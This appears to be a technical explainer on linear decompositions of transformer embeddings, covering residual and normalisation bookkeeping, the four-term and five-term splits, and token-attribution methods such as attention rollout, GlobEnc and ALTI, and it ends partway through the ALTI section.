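# Linear decompositions of transformer embeddings and whether they are empirically meaningful

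## How a transformer builds a hidden vector by addition

A linear decomposition of a transformer embedding rewrites one of the network's internal vectors as a sum of other vectors, each attributed to a part of the network or of the input. The transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced it for machine translation. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it represents each token by a list of numbers called the token's hidden vector, or embedding. Some writers use "embedding" only for the vector that enters the first layer, but in the literature on decompositions it also refers to the vectors of later layers.

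The numbers in a hidden vector have no labels, so a researcher cannot tell just by reading them why a model produced some output. If the vector is written as a sum of terms, such as one from the source sentence and one from the translation so far, the researcher can measure which term is longer or which points more nearly in the direction of the whole vector. Mickus and Vázquez (2023), in *Why bother with geometry?*, examined whether such measurements tell us anything about what translation models do, and ended up doubtful.

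### One token through one layer

The model stores a table with one learned vector for each token in its vocabulary. It looks up the vector for each input token, which in the original transformer has 512 numbers. This vector is the same wherever the token occurs, so the model adds a second one, the positional encoding, which depends only on the token's place in the sequence. BERT, a text-encoding model that Google researchers released in 2018, adds a third vector to mark which segment of the text the token belongs to. The sum of these vectors is the input embedding.

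Each layer then applies a series of sublayers. The first is attention, which moves information between tokens. From the hidden vector $x_j$ of every token $j$ the model computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplying $x_j$ by a learned matrix and adding a learned constant. To update token $t$, it takes the dot product of $t$'s query with every token's key, divides by a constant, and passes the scores through the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. The output for token $t$ is the sum of all the value vectors under those weights:

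$$\sum_j \alpha_{tj}\,(W_V x_j + b_V)$$

Here $\alpha_{tj}$ is the attention weight from token $t$ to token $j$. Because the weights sum to one, the constant $b_V$ comes out of the sum unchanged for every input sentence.

In practice, a transformer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original model has eight, and each works on vectors of 64 numbers. In the textbook description, the model joins the eight results end to end and multiplies the long vector by an output matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) points out that you get the same result if you cut the output matrix into eight blocks, multiply each head's result by its own block, and add the products. The output of attention is therefore a sum over heads and, within each head, a sum over tokens.

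The feed-forward layer comes next. It treats each token separately:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector, from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original model, and $W_2$ returns it to its original number of entries. Between these two steps, the activation function $\phi$ acts on each of the 2,048 numbers separately. The original model used ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Other transformers use GELU or swish, which are smooth curves of roughly the same shape. Without $\phi$, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, and the layer would be a linear map.

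The model adds the output $S(x)$ of each attention or feed-forward sublayer to the sublayer's input $x$, rather than replacing $x$. This addition, called the residual connection, is the main reason that decompositions are possible.

Layer normalisation keeps the numbers in a workable range. For a vector $v$ it computes the mean $m$ and the standard deviation $s$ of the vector's own components, and returns

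$$\mathrm{LN}(v) = g \odot \frac{v - m\vec{1}}{s} + b$$

where $\vec{1}$ is a vector of ones, the sign $\odot$ stands for multiplication component by component, and $g$ and $b$ are a learned gain and a learned bias. Many models use a simplified version, RMSNorm, which leaves out the mean.

The transformer has biases in the value vectors, the attention output, and the normalisation, and two more in the feed-forward layer. Training sets these biases, and they are the same for every input sentence. They still contribute to the hidden vector, so a decomposition has to assign them to one or more of its terms.

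### Encoders, decoders and cross-attention

The original transformer has two stacks of layers, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the source sentence, say a Russian one. Each of its layers has the two sublayers described above, and every token can attend to every other. The decoder produces the English translation one token at a time, and each of its layers has three sublayers. The first is self-attention, which covers only the translation so far because a mask sets the weights on later positions to zero. The second is cross-attention, which takes its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder's output. The third is the feed-forward layer.

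The source sentence reaches the decoder only through cross-attention. A decoder's hidden vector therefore draws on both the source sentence and the translation so far. How much comes from each matters because a model that relies too heavily on its own translation might produce fluent English that has little to do with the Russian. This issue doesn't arise in BERT, which has only an encoder, or in most of today's chat models, which have only a decoder stack without cross-attention.

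The translation models of Mickus and Vázquez closely follow the original transformer design, with six encoder layers, six decoder layers and eight attention heads, but use swish as the activation function. Each decoder layer has three sublayers, each with one residual addition and one normalisation, so a token goes through eighteen of each between its input embedding and its final hidden vector.

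### Where the normalisation sits

The order of those last two operations matters a good deal. The original transformer adds first and normalises afterwards, and so do BERT and the translation models just described. This arrangement goes by the name of post-norm:

$$x_{\text{next}} = \mathrm{LN}(x + S(x))$$

Most current language models normalise only what goes into the sublayer, and leave the running sum alone. This is pre-norm:

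$$x_{\text{next}} = x + S(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

A pre-norm model applies one further normalisation after its last layer, just before it makes a prediction.

The field switched from post-norm to pre-norm to make training easier, not to help interpretability. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) showed that post-norm produces large gradients near the output at the start of training, so engineers have to start with a tiny learning rate and raise it gradually. Without this warm-up, a post-norm model scored 8.45 BLEU on a German–English translation task, against about 34 with it. (BLEU measures a translation's overlap with a reference translation.) Pre-norm models trained well without the warm-up. Post-norm was still a reasonable choice for translation. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2019 comparison by Nguyen and Salazar that favoured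 pre-norm in most settings but found post-norm better for translation with plenty of training data.

For decompositions the difference is easy to state. In a pre-norm model one can unroll the additions all the way down, as the Kimi Team (2026) does in *Attention Residuals*:

$$h_l = h_1 + \sum_{i=1}^{l-1} f_i(h_i)$$

The hidden vector $h_l$ entering sublayer $l$ is the input embedding $h_1$ plus the output $f_i(h_i)$ of every earlier sublayer, each with a weight of one. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream and think of it as a channel that carries information between layers, since it does no processing of its own.

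In a post-norm model, each normalisation after a contribution is added divides it by that step's $s$ and multiplies it by that step's $g$. An eighteen-sublayer decoder therefore rescales the input embedding eighteen times and the last feed-forward output once. The hidden vector is still a sum, but of rescaled vectors, and the final size of a contribution depends partly on how early it was added.

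Some recent models fit neither description. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalise each sublayer's output as well as its input, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes, so the vectors they add have already been rescaled. Other models have replaced the plain sum. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain the reason in *GHC*. When every output has weight one, later layers count for less and less, and information from early layers becomes hard to recover. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) widens the residual stream into several parallel streams and mixes them with matrices that the model computes from the input. In the *Attention Residuals* design, each layer takes a weighted sum of all earlier outputs, with softmax weights instead of weights of one. Kimi announced in July 2026 that K3, its open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses this design, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*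 (2026) describes another model that does. One can still write the hidden vectors of such models as sums, but the sums contain more coefficients that vary with the input.

### Freezing the non-linear parts

Suppose a hidden vector is the sum of two parts, $x = a + b$, where $a$ comes from the source sentence and $b$ from the translation so far. To track the parts through the next step, we need the step's effect on $a + b$ to equal its effect on $a$ plus its effect on $b$. Matrix multiplication and residual addition both have this property. A bias is a constant, so we can treat it as a separate part.

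Attention as a whole does not distribute over addition, because the weights $\alpha_{tj}$ depend on the hidden vectors through the softmax. But if we run the model on the sentence, record the weights it computes, and treat them as constants, attention becomes a weighted sum, which does distribute. A frozen quantity is a value, like these weights, that the model computes non-linearly and the analyst then holds constant.

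Layer normalisation yields to the same treatment. Take $a = (4, 1, 1, 0)$ and $b = (1, 4, 0, 1)$, so that $x = (5, 5, 1, 1)$, with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. With a gain of one and no bias, normalisation gives $(1, 1, -1, -1)$. If we freeze the mean and the standard deviation, the result splits into three parts:

- $a/2 = (2,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0)$
- $b/2 = (0.5,\ 2,\ 0,\ 0.5)$
- a constant $-1.5$ in every position, from the subtraction of the mean

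These add up to $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, as they should. If we instead normalise $a$ and $b$ separately, we divide each by its own standard deviation of 1.5, and the results add up to $(1.33, 1.33, -1.33, -1.33)$, which is wrong. The split works only because both parts use the divisor 2, which is computed from $a$ and $b$ together. Without $b$, the model would have divided $a$ by 1.5, so $a/2$ is $a$'s part in what the model did compute, not what it would have computed from $a$ alone.

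In *How to Dissect a Muppet*, Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022) split each of BERT's hidden vectors into four terms, one each for the input embedding, attention, the feed-forward layers and the biases. They warn that the terms are not independent of one another, since the scaling factors depend on the size of earlier hidden vectors.

They also identify the activation function as the one step that freezing does not settle. Suppose that at one of the 2,048 positions inside a feed-forward layer, $a$ contributes 3 and $b$ contributes $-2$. ReLU receives their sum, 1, and returns 1. Applied to each separately, it returns 3 and 0, which add up to 3. In attention and normalisation, the model's formulas contain a number that multiplies a whole vector, and the analyst only has to record it. The formula for the feed-forward layer contains no such number. The analyst can supply one, for example by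 treating ReLU as multiplying its input by 1 here, which credits 3 to $a$ and $-2$ to $b$. The analyst can also argue that $b$ alone would have produced nothing, and credit the whole output of 1 to $a$. Both accounts sum to the correct output, and nothing in the architecture favours either.

This is a problem for an analyst who wants to trace everything back to the input tokens, because they need a rule for splitting up the feed-forward layers' output. Measuring how much those layers contributed doesn't require splitting it.

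### Three questions for any decomposition

A decomposition is exact if its terms sum to the model's hidden vector within rounding error. Decompositions of BERT and of translation models have passed this numerical check. Mickus and colleagues found agreement to within one part in ten million on each component. Mickus and Vázquez set a similar tolerance for all their experiments. To meet it, they had to compute with 64-bit numbers, although they had trained the models with 16-bit ones.

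The split is generally not unique, even without considering the activation function. In the normalisation example, the constant $-1.5$ went into its own part, and Mickus and colleagues likewise group the mean with the biases. But the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so one could instead subtract 1.5 from every component of $a$ and of $b$ before dividing by 2. The total would stay the same and the constant part would vanish, but the parts for $a$ and $b$ would both change in length and direction. The length of $a$'s part therefore depends on this choice as well as on the model.

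The exactness of a decomposition doesn't show that it tells us anything about the model's behaviour, because any vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, most of them of no interest. Mickus and Vázquez observe that nothing guarantees a link between the arrangement of a model's embeddings and the quality of its output. Experiments have to show such a link. Measurements of the decomposition should change with translation quality, or predict the effect of removing a word or a component. To explain more than one particular network, they should also come out much the same when someone retrains the model from a different random start.

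## Splitting a hidden vector by component

The most direct way to split a hidden vector is by the part of the network that wrote each piece of it. For an encoder such as BERT, Mickus and colleagues use four terms:

$$e_t = i_t + h_t + f_t + c_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the hidden vector of token $t$, $i_t$ comes from the input embedding, $h_t$ from attention, $f_t$ from the feed-forward layers and $c_t$ from the biases. Because BERT is a post-norm model, most of the derivation consists of tracking which normalisations each contribution passes through before reaching the final vector.

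### One sublayer

Number the sublayers from 1 to $\Lambda$, and leave out the token index for now. Sublayer $\lambda$ receives a vector $x_{\lambda-1}$, computes its output $S_\lambda(x_{\lambda-1})$, adds the two, and normalises the sum with mean $m_\lambda$, standard deviation $s_\lambda$, gain $g_\lambda$ and bias $b_\lambda$. Suppose we run the model and record $s_\lambda$. Dividing by it and applying the gain then amounts to multiplying each entry of the vector by its own fixed number. A diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere off its diagonal, does the same thing:

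$$T_\lambda = \frac{1}{s_\lambda}\begin{pmatrix} g_{\lambda,1} & & 0\\ & \ddots & \\ 0 & & g_{\lambda,d}\end{pmatrix}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries. The vector that leaves the sublayer is

$$x_\lambda = T_\lambda\big(x_{\lambda-1} + S_\lambda(x_{\lambda-1}) - m_\lambda\vec 1\big) + b_\lambda$$

and multiplying out the bracket gives

$$x_\lambda = T_\lambda x_{\lambda-1} + T_\lambda S_\lambda(x_{\lambda-1}) - m_\lambda T_\lambda\vec 1 + b_\lambda$$

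These four pieces are the rescaled input, the rescaled sublayer output, a shift from the subtraction of the mean, and the bias.

Take the input $(2, 0, 1, -1)$ and the sublayer output $(1, 1, -2, 2)$, with all gains 1 and all biases 0. Their sum is $(3, 1, -1, 1)$, which has mean 1. The deviations from the mean are $(2, 0, -2, 0)$ and their average square is 2, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt 2$ and the normalised vector is $(\sqrt 2, 0, -\sqrt 2, 0)$. The terms are:

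| Term | Before scaling | After dividing by √2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (2, 0, 1, −1) | (1.414, 0, 0.707, −0.707) |
| Sublayer output | (1, 1, −2, 2) | (0.707, 0.707, −1.414, 1.414) |
| Mean shift | (−1, −1, −1, −1) | (−0.707, −0.707, −0.707, −0.707) |
| Sum | (2, 0, −2, 0) | (1.414, 0, −1.414, 0) |

The last row matches the normalised vector. Its two zeros come from terms that cancel, such as the sublayer's 0.707 and the mean shift of −0.707 in the second entry.

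### The next sublayer

The second sublayer goes through the same steps with $x_1$ as its input:

$$x_2 = T_2x_1 + T_2S_2(x_1) - m_2T_2\vec 1 + b_2$$

We now replace the first $x_1$ on the right by the four pieces we already have:

$$x_2 = T_2T_1x_0 + T_2T_1S_1(x_0) + T_2S_2(x_1) + \big[\,T_2b_1 + b_2 - m_1T_2T_1\vec 1 - m_2T_2\vec 1\,\big]$$

If the first sublayer is attention and the second is a feed-forward layer, these are the input, attention, feed-forward and bias terms after one full layer, in that order. The product $T_2T_1$ is also diagonal, and each entry is the product of the two corresponding gains divided by $s_1s_2$.

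We expanded $x_1$ only in the residual term. We did not expand it inside $S_2(x_1)$, so the decomposition holds even though the activation function is nonlinear.

The second normalisation also rescales the older terms. In the same example, suppose the second sublayer outputs an exact copy of its input, $(\sqrt 2, 0, -\sqrt 2, 0)$. The sum is then twice as long, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and normalising it gives $(\sqrt 2, 0, -\sqrt 2, 0)$ again. The hidden vector is unchanged, but the input term, the first sublayer's term and the mean shift have all halved. The input term, for example, has gone from $(1.414, 0, 0.707, -0.707)$ to $(0.707, 0, 0.354, -0.354)$. The second sublayer's term is $(0.707, 0, -0.707, 0)$, which is half of the total.

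### The four terms in full

Each further layer repeats these steps: rescale the existing terms, add the new outputs to the terms they belong to, and put the new biases with the old ones. To write the result compactly, let $P_\lambda$ stand for the combined effect of every normalisation from number $\lambda$ to the last:

$$P_\lambda v = \frac{g_\lambda\odot g_{\lambda+1}\odot\cdots\odot g_\Lambda}{s_\lambda\, s_{\lambda+1}\cdots s_\Lambda}\odot v$$

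An encoder layer $l$ has attention as sublayer $2l-1$ and the feed-forward layer as sublayer $2l$. For an encoder with $L$ layers, the terms for token $t$ are then

$$i_t = P_1x_{0,t}$$

$$h_t = \sum_{l=1}^{L}P_{2l-1}\sum_k\sum_j \alpha_{l,k,t,j}\,Z_{l,k}\,x_{l,j}$$

$$f_t = \sum_{l=1}^{L}P_{2l}\,\tilde f_{l,t}$$

$$c_t = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{\Lambda}\big(P_{\lambda+1}b_\lambda + P_\lambda\beta_\lambda - m_\lambda P_\lambda\vec 1\big)$$

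In the attention term, $k$ runs over heads and $j$ over tokens, $x_{l,j}$ is the hidden vector of token $j$ at the input to layer $l$, and $Z_{l,k}$ is the head's value matrix followed by its block of the output matrix. In the feed-forward term, $\tilde f_{l,t}$ is the layer's output without its final bias. In the bias term, $\beta_\lambda$ is the output bias of sublayer $\lambda$, which for attention includes the value biases. $P_{\Lambda+1}$ leaves a vector unchanged because nothing remains to be applied after the last normalisation. The scales $s_\lambda$ and means $m_\lambda$ are those of token $t$, and each token has its own.

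BERT also normalises the input embedding once before the first sublayer. This normalisation, numbered step 0, adds one factor to $i_t$ and one bias and mean shift to $c_t$. BERT base has twelve layers, so its input embedding goes through 25 normalisations and its last feed-forward output through one. In every layer, the feed-forward output goes through one fewer normalisation than the attention output, and Mickus and colleagues suspect that this affects the size of the two terms.

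Each piece counts towards the component that last wrote it. Everything that attention copies from other tokens' hidden vectors therefore goes into $h_t$, including the input embeddings, feed-forward outputs and biases those vectors already contain. The term $i_t$ covers only the part of token $t$'s own input embedding that travels along the residual connections.

Under the same rule, $c_t$ does not contain the effect of every bias. The feed-forward bias added before the activation function contributes to $f_t$. The query and key biases affect the attention weights, and no term contains them as vectors. Mickus and colleagues regard $f_t$ as the main black box left in the formula, since a fitted linear map leaves 30 to 60 per cent of the variance in BERT's feed-forward outputs unexplained.

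### Why the bias term has few dimensions

The term $c_t$ varies from token to token because the formula divides the biases by standard deviations that vary, and the means vary too. Each mean or standard deviation is a single number, so it can only stretch, shrink or reverse a fixed vector. So $c_t$ is always a weighted sum of the same fixed vectors, which we can count.

Each normalisation contributes two fixed vectors. The first comes from subtracting the mean and is the vector of ones multiplied by all the gains from that normalisation onwards. The second is the normalisation's own bias plus the output bias of the sublayer that follows it. These two biases can share a vector because both enter the running sum before the next normalisation, so the same scales apply to both from there on. BERT base has 25 normalisations and therefore 50 fixed vectors, whose weighted sums span at most 50 dimensions.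 So $c_t$ lies in a subspace with at most about 6.5 per cent of the model's 768 dimensions, even though by one measure it makes up 23 per cent of the final vector.

In the appendix that derives this bound, Mickus and colleagues mistakenly pair each sublayer's bias with the bias of the normalisation after it, when their formula for $c_t$ pairs it with the one before. Correcting the pairing does not change the count of 50.

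*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) subtracts each term's mean from that term instead of grouping the mean shifts with the biases. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) does the same by multiplying each term by a matrix with $1-\frac1n$ on the diagonal and $-\frac1n$ everywhere else, where $n$ is the number of entries in each term.

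In the worked example, the input and the sublayer output each have a mean of 0.5. Under that convention the example has only two terms, $(1.061, -0.354, 0.354, -1.061)$ for the input and $(0.354, 0.354, -1.768, 1.061)$ for the sublayer. The input term's length falls from 1.73 to 1.58 and the sublayer term's from 2.24 to 2.12. In BERT the mean-shift vectors would disappear, and the bias term would lie in at most 25 dimensions instead of 50. The exact size of the subspace therefore depends partly on the convention, but it is small either way.

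### Five terms for a translation decoder

A decoder has two kinds of attention, and an analyst of translation will want to keep them apart. Mickus and Vázquez therefore use five terms. Write $h^{\text{src}}_t$ for what cross-attention brings in from the source sentence and $h^{\text{tgt}}_t$ for what self-attention brings in from the translation so far. Then

$$e_t = i_t + h^{\text{src}}_t + h^{\text{tgt}}_t + f_t + c_t$$

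The derivation is the same, except that each layer now has three sublayers: self-attention is number $3l-2$, cross-attention $3l-1$ and the feed-forward layer $3l$. With $\tilde h$ and $\tilde f$ for sublayer outputs without their biases,

$$h^{\text{tgt}}_t = \sum_{l=1}^{L}P_{3l-2}\,\tilde h^{\text{tgt}}_{l,t}\qquad h^{\text{src}}_t = \sum_{l=1}^{L}P_{3l-1}\,\tilde h^{\text{src}}_{l,t}\qquad f_t = \sum_{l=1}^{L}P_{3l}\,\tilde f_{l,t}$$

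The input term is still $P_1x_{0,t}$, and the formula for $c_t$ changes only in that it runs over $3L$ sublayers. In the six-layer translation models, the bias term lies in at most 37 dimensions: two for each of the eighteen normalisations, plus one for the first sublayer's bias, which is unpaired because no normalisation precedes that sublayer.

In the first decoder layer, $h^{\text{src}}_t$ is nearly the influence of the source sentence and $h^{\text{tgt}}_t$ nearly that of the translation so far. Self-attention there takes only the input embeddings of the English tokens as input, and cross-attention then adds vectors from the Russian sentence. By the second layer, the hidden vectors of the English tokens already contain information from the Russian sentence, and self-attention copies some of it into $h^{\text{tgt}}_t$. The feed-forward layers transform this mixture, and their output goes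 into $f_t$. The vectors that cross-attention copies come from the source sentence, but its weights depend on queries from the decoder, so the translation so far also affects which Russian words contribute to $h^{\text{src}}_t$.

The five terms therefore correctly show which sublayers produced the vector, but measuring how much of it ultimately comes from the Russian words requires a different split.

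### When normalisation comes first

Pre-norm models need much less bookkeeping, because every contribution to the running sum passes through the final normalisation and no other. If $T$ is its diagonal matrix, $m$ its mean and $b$ its bias, the final vector is

$$e_t = T\Big(x_{0,t} + \sum_{\lambda=1}^{\Lambda}S_{\lambda,t} - m\vec 1\Big) + b$$

where $S_{\lambda,t}$ is what sublayer $\lambda$ adds for token $t$. The products of gains and standard deviations are gone. With RMSNorm there is no mean to subtract. *DePass* (2025), which presents a method for following separate contributions through such models, simply applies the recorded scale to each part and recovers the hidden vector exactly. If the model has no biases either, $c_t$ disappears.

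Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, used this simple form to study how language models pick up a labelling task from examples in the prompt. A prompt might label complaints "bar" and compliments "foo", then ask for the label of a new sentence. They measured the margin, meaning the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other one. Since the model computes these scores from the final vector by a matrix multiplication, a sum for the vector is also a sum for the margin:

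$$\text{margin} = \frac{w\cdot x_0 + \sum_k w\cdot a_k + \sum_l w\cdot f_l}{\rho}$$

Here $a_k$ is the output of attention head $k$, where $k$ runs over the heads in all layers, $f_l$ is the output of feed-forward layer $l$, and $\rho$ is the root mean square of the running sum. The vector $w$ is the difference between the two labels' output vectors, multiplied by the final gain. In Qwen3-4B, an open model with 36 layers, the average margin on prompts with twelve examples was 0.68 nats (natural-log units), which means that the model gave the correct label about twice the probability of the other. Attention contributed 0.66 nats in layers 30 to 35 and 0.14 in layers 21 to 29, while the late feed-forward layers subtracted 0.11.

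These figures show how crediting the component that wrote last can mislead. From other experiments, Gao and Gao concluded that heads in layers 21 to 29 find the matching examples and collect their labels, and that heads in the last six layers then read those labels and turn them into a prediction. The heads in the last six layers get most of the credit, although the information came from the earlier heads.

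The attribution method in *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) assumes a pre-norm model, and the paper warns that the original BERT, which is post-norm, would need a different decomposition. The method also omits the attention and feed-forward biases, on the grounds that constants carry no information about a particular input. That is reasonable for comparing inputs, but the remaining terms no longer add up to the hidden vector.

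### Layers, heads and neurons

Both $h_t$ and $f_t$ are themselves sums over layers, so we can keep their pieces separate whenever we want more detail. BERT base has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers. Its attention term therefore splits into 144 head terms, and each of those splits further by the token that the head copied from:

$$P_{2l-1}\,\alpha_{l,k,t,j}\,Z_{l,k}\,x_{l,j}$$

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) computes one number for the direct effect of each layer, head and source position on the score of a possible next token. Its formula ignores normalisation. Leaving out the final division doesn't distort comparisons between contributions to a single prediction, since they all share the same divisor. Comparisons between predictions are less reliable because the divisor changes.

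The feed-forward term can also be split, by neuron. The last step of a feed-forward layer multiplies a list of activations by a matrix, which is the same as summing the matrix's columns, weighted by the activations. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) treats each weighted column as the contribution of one neuron. We then know how much each neuron added, but because of the activation function, we still don't know which part of the input made it active.

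If we stop the sum at layer 5 and end the products in $P_\lambda$ at that layer's last normalisation, the same formulas give the four terms of the hidden vector at layer 5. An analyst can follow the terms through the network by repeating this at each layer.

How finely the vector is split affects what one sees. Two heads that write large vectors in opposite directions nearly cancel, so a short $h_t$ may contain large contributions from both. An effect may also be spread over many heads. When Gao and Gao changed their prompts so that the other label became correct, Qwen's margin moved by 1.33 nats. Fourteen heads accounted for half of the direct change, and it took 46 to account for 80 per cent.

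### Checking that the terms add up

With this many products and biases it is easy to make a mistake in code, so a numerical check is worth having. If $\hat e$ is the sum of the terms, Mickus and Vázquez require each entry to satisfy

$$|e - \hat e| \le 10^{-8} + 10^{-5}\,|\hat e|$$

This tolerance required 64-bit numbers. The 16-bit numbers from training hold about three significant digits, which is too few. Numbers with 32 bits probably fail because of cancellation, although their roughly seven digits would otherwise be enough for a relative tolerance of one in 100,000. In the worked example, the second entry is $0 + 0.707 - 0.707 = 0$. When the total is zero, the relative allowance is also zero, which leaves only the absolute allowance of $10^{-8}$. Rounding alone can change a 32-bit number near 0.7 by $3\times10^{-8}$, which exceeds that allowance.

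Gao and Gao's check was looser. Their sum differed from the model's margin by an average of 0.045 nats in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B. They ran the models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, so some disagreement was inevitable. The error is noticeable next to a margin of 0.68, but small enough to show that no large contribution is missing.

Such a check would catch only errors like a forgotten bias or a misplaced gain. Gao and Gao describe their formula as an accounting identity, and they used separate experiments to test whether the heads they had named were enough to produce the behaviour.

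### How the terms depend on one another

The extended example shows that the terms are not independent, as Mickus and colleagues warn. The second sublayer's output halved the input term, although the input had not changed. In a real model, a short input term could likewise mean either that the embedding was small to begin with or that the sublayers added a lot.

That example also shows that a sublayer can get credit without making a difference. The second sublayer doubled the running sum and normalisation undid the doubling, but the sublayer was still credited with half of the result. *READ* (2026), a study of video models, describes the same problem for contributions to a classifier's score. The final normalisation removes the length of the running sum, so an input that only lengthens the sum doesn't change the score, but the usual decomposition still credits it. The effect could be large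 in these models, because the typical block moved the running sum by 24 per cent of its length and the first block by 97 per cent.

Researchers agree on the arithmetic but use the word "exact" differently. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) splits a normalised vector into a token part, a position part and a bias, much as Mickus and colleagues would, but calls the split approximate because both parts still affect the shared standard deviation.

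One way to remove this coupling is to take out the normalisation layers that cause it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) does this for every GPT-2 model, with only a small rise in loss (0.03 for the largest). In the resulting models, a component's term gives its exact direct effect on a prediction, which is the change from deleting that term while holding every other component's output fixed.

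But in a real run, deleting an early contribution would also change the later sublayers' outputs, because each sublayer computes its output from the running sum. This dependence would exist even without normalisation, and it is why Mickus and colleagues say that their formula does not fully disentangle the model's computations. They still see some reason to treat the sublayers as partly separate, because earlier researchers had found that one can swap some transformer layers, or insert new computations between sublayers, without ruining the model. Mickus and colleagues reason that if the order matters so little, it is fair to describe a sublayer by what it adds.

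## Splitting a hidden vector by input token

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) showed why attention weights can be misleading as a measure of which words the information in a hidden vector came from. Many early studies of transformers used them this way, reasoning that if token $t$ gives token $j$ a weight of 0.8, then $j$ supplies most of what $t$ receives.

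### Weights and lengths

An attention head adds up vectors of the form $\alpha_{tj}\,f(x_j)$, where $\alpha_{tj}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is token $j$'s value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix. The length of each product depends on both factors, so a weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 1 adds less than a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 10. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measured the length of the whole product.

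Earlier researchers had found that many of BERT's attention heads give very large weights to the separator token, which marks the end of a text segment, but that changing those weights hardly affects BERT's predictions. Using 992 Wikipedia passages, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's vectors tend to be short where its weights are large (a rank correlation of −0.69). The two factors largely cancel, so the separator can get a large weight and still add almost nothing to the head's output. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. The vectors of rare words were also longer than those of common words, a difference that did not appear in the weights.

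They also checked the measure against word alignments in German–English translation. For each English word they picked the German word with either the largest weight or the longest weighted vector, and compared the pairs with a reference alignment. In the best layer the error rate was 29.8 per cent with weights and 25.0 per cent with lengths, averaged over five training runs. GIZA++, a program built for word alignment, had an error rate of 21.0 per cent.

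Most of what leaves an attention block is the token's own previous vector, carried by the residual connection. The follow-up paper, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measures how much of a token's vector comes from other tokens in one attention block. It splits the vector into a part from other tokens and a part from the token itself, then divides the length of the first part by the sum of the two lengths. In BERT base, the share from other tokens is 97 per cent when computed from attention weights alone and 85 per cent when computed from the lengths of the attention vectors. Including the residual connection lowers it to 22 per cent, and including normalisation as well lowers it to 19 per cent.

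### Chaining the layers by rollout

These figures describe one layer at a time. From the second layer on, the vectors at the other positions are already mixtures, so "token $j$" no longer means the $j$-th word of the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a simple way to trace the mixtures back, called attention rollout. For each layer, take the matrix $A$ of attention weights averaged over heads, and mix it with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual connection:

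$$\hat A = 0.5\,A + 0.5\,I$$

Rollout then multiplies the matrices of all the layers together. The entry in row $t$ and column $u$ of the product is the share of token $t$'s final vector that rollout attributes to input token $u$.

In an example with two tokens and two layers, the first token can attend only to itself. In the first layer, the second token's attention weights are 0.75 on the first token and 0.25 on itself, so its row in $\hat A$ is $(0.375, 0.625)$. In the second layer, both weights are 0.5, so its row is $(0.25, 0.75)$. The first token contributes to the second token's final vector by two paths. It contributes 0.25 directly through the second layer. It also contributes 0.375 to the second token's vector in the first layer, and the second layer keeps 0.75 of that vector, which adds $0.75 \times 0.375 \approx 0.28$. The first token's total share is therefore about 0.53.

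This would be correct if attention copied hidden vectors unchanged and the network had no normalisation or feed-forward layers. Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge that they make many simplifying assumptions, and they warn that rollout favours early tokens in a decoder, where no token can attend to later ones. The even split between attention and the residual connection is another weak point, given the 19 per cent measured in BERT. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which applies the method to regression models, uses words such as "influence" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, not for how the hidden vectors evolve.

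Two later methods keep the matrix multiplication but fill the matrices with better scores. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) follows each token's vector through a whole encoder layer. It takes what attention brings from token $j$ to token $t$, adds the residual vector if $j$ and $t$ are the same token, and applies the first normalisation with its standard deviation frozen. It then carries the result along the second residual connection and through the second normalisation, and uses the length of the final vector as the score. *GlobEnc* leaves out the feed-forward layer's output because of the activation function, although that output still affects the second standard deviation.

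To see which steps mattered, they compared the rolled-out scores with a gradient-based measure of each word's importance in a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. Plain rollout had a rank correlation of −0.24 with the gradient measure. Using vector lengths and including the first residual connection raised the correlation to 0.73. Adding only the first normalisation lowered it to −0.21, and including both normalisations raised it to 0.77. Gradients are not a ground truth, so these correlations measure agreement between two methods rather than accuracy. Still, the drop to −0.21 shows that accounting for only part of a layer can produce very misleading scores.

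ALTI, the method that *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* introduced, stops at the first normalisation and changes the score instead. Length ignores direction, and in many transformers a few dimensions with very large values dominate it. ALTI therefore measures how close each token's vector is to the output, using the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between entries. If $y_t$ is the output of the attention block and $v_{tj}$ the part from token $j$, then

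$$c_{tj} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \|y_t\|_1 - \|y_t - v_{tj}\|_1\big)}{\sum_{j'}\max\big(0,\ \|y_t\|_1 - \|y_t - v_{tj'}\|_1\big)}$$

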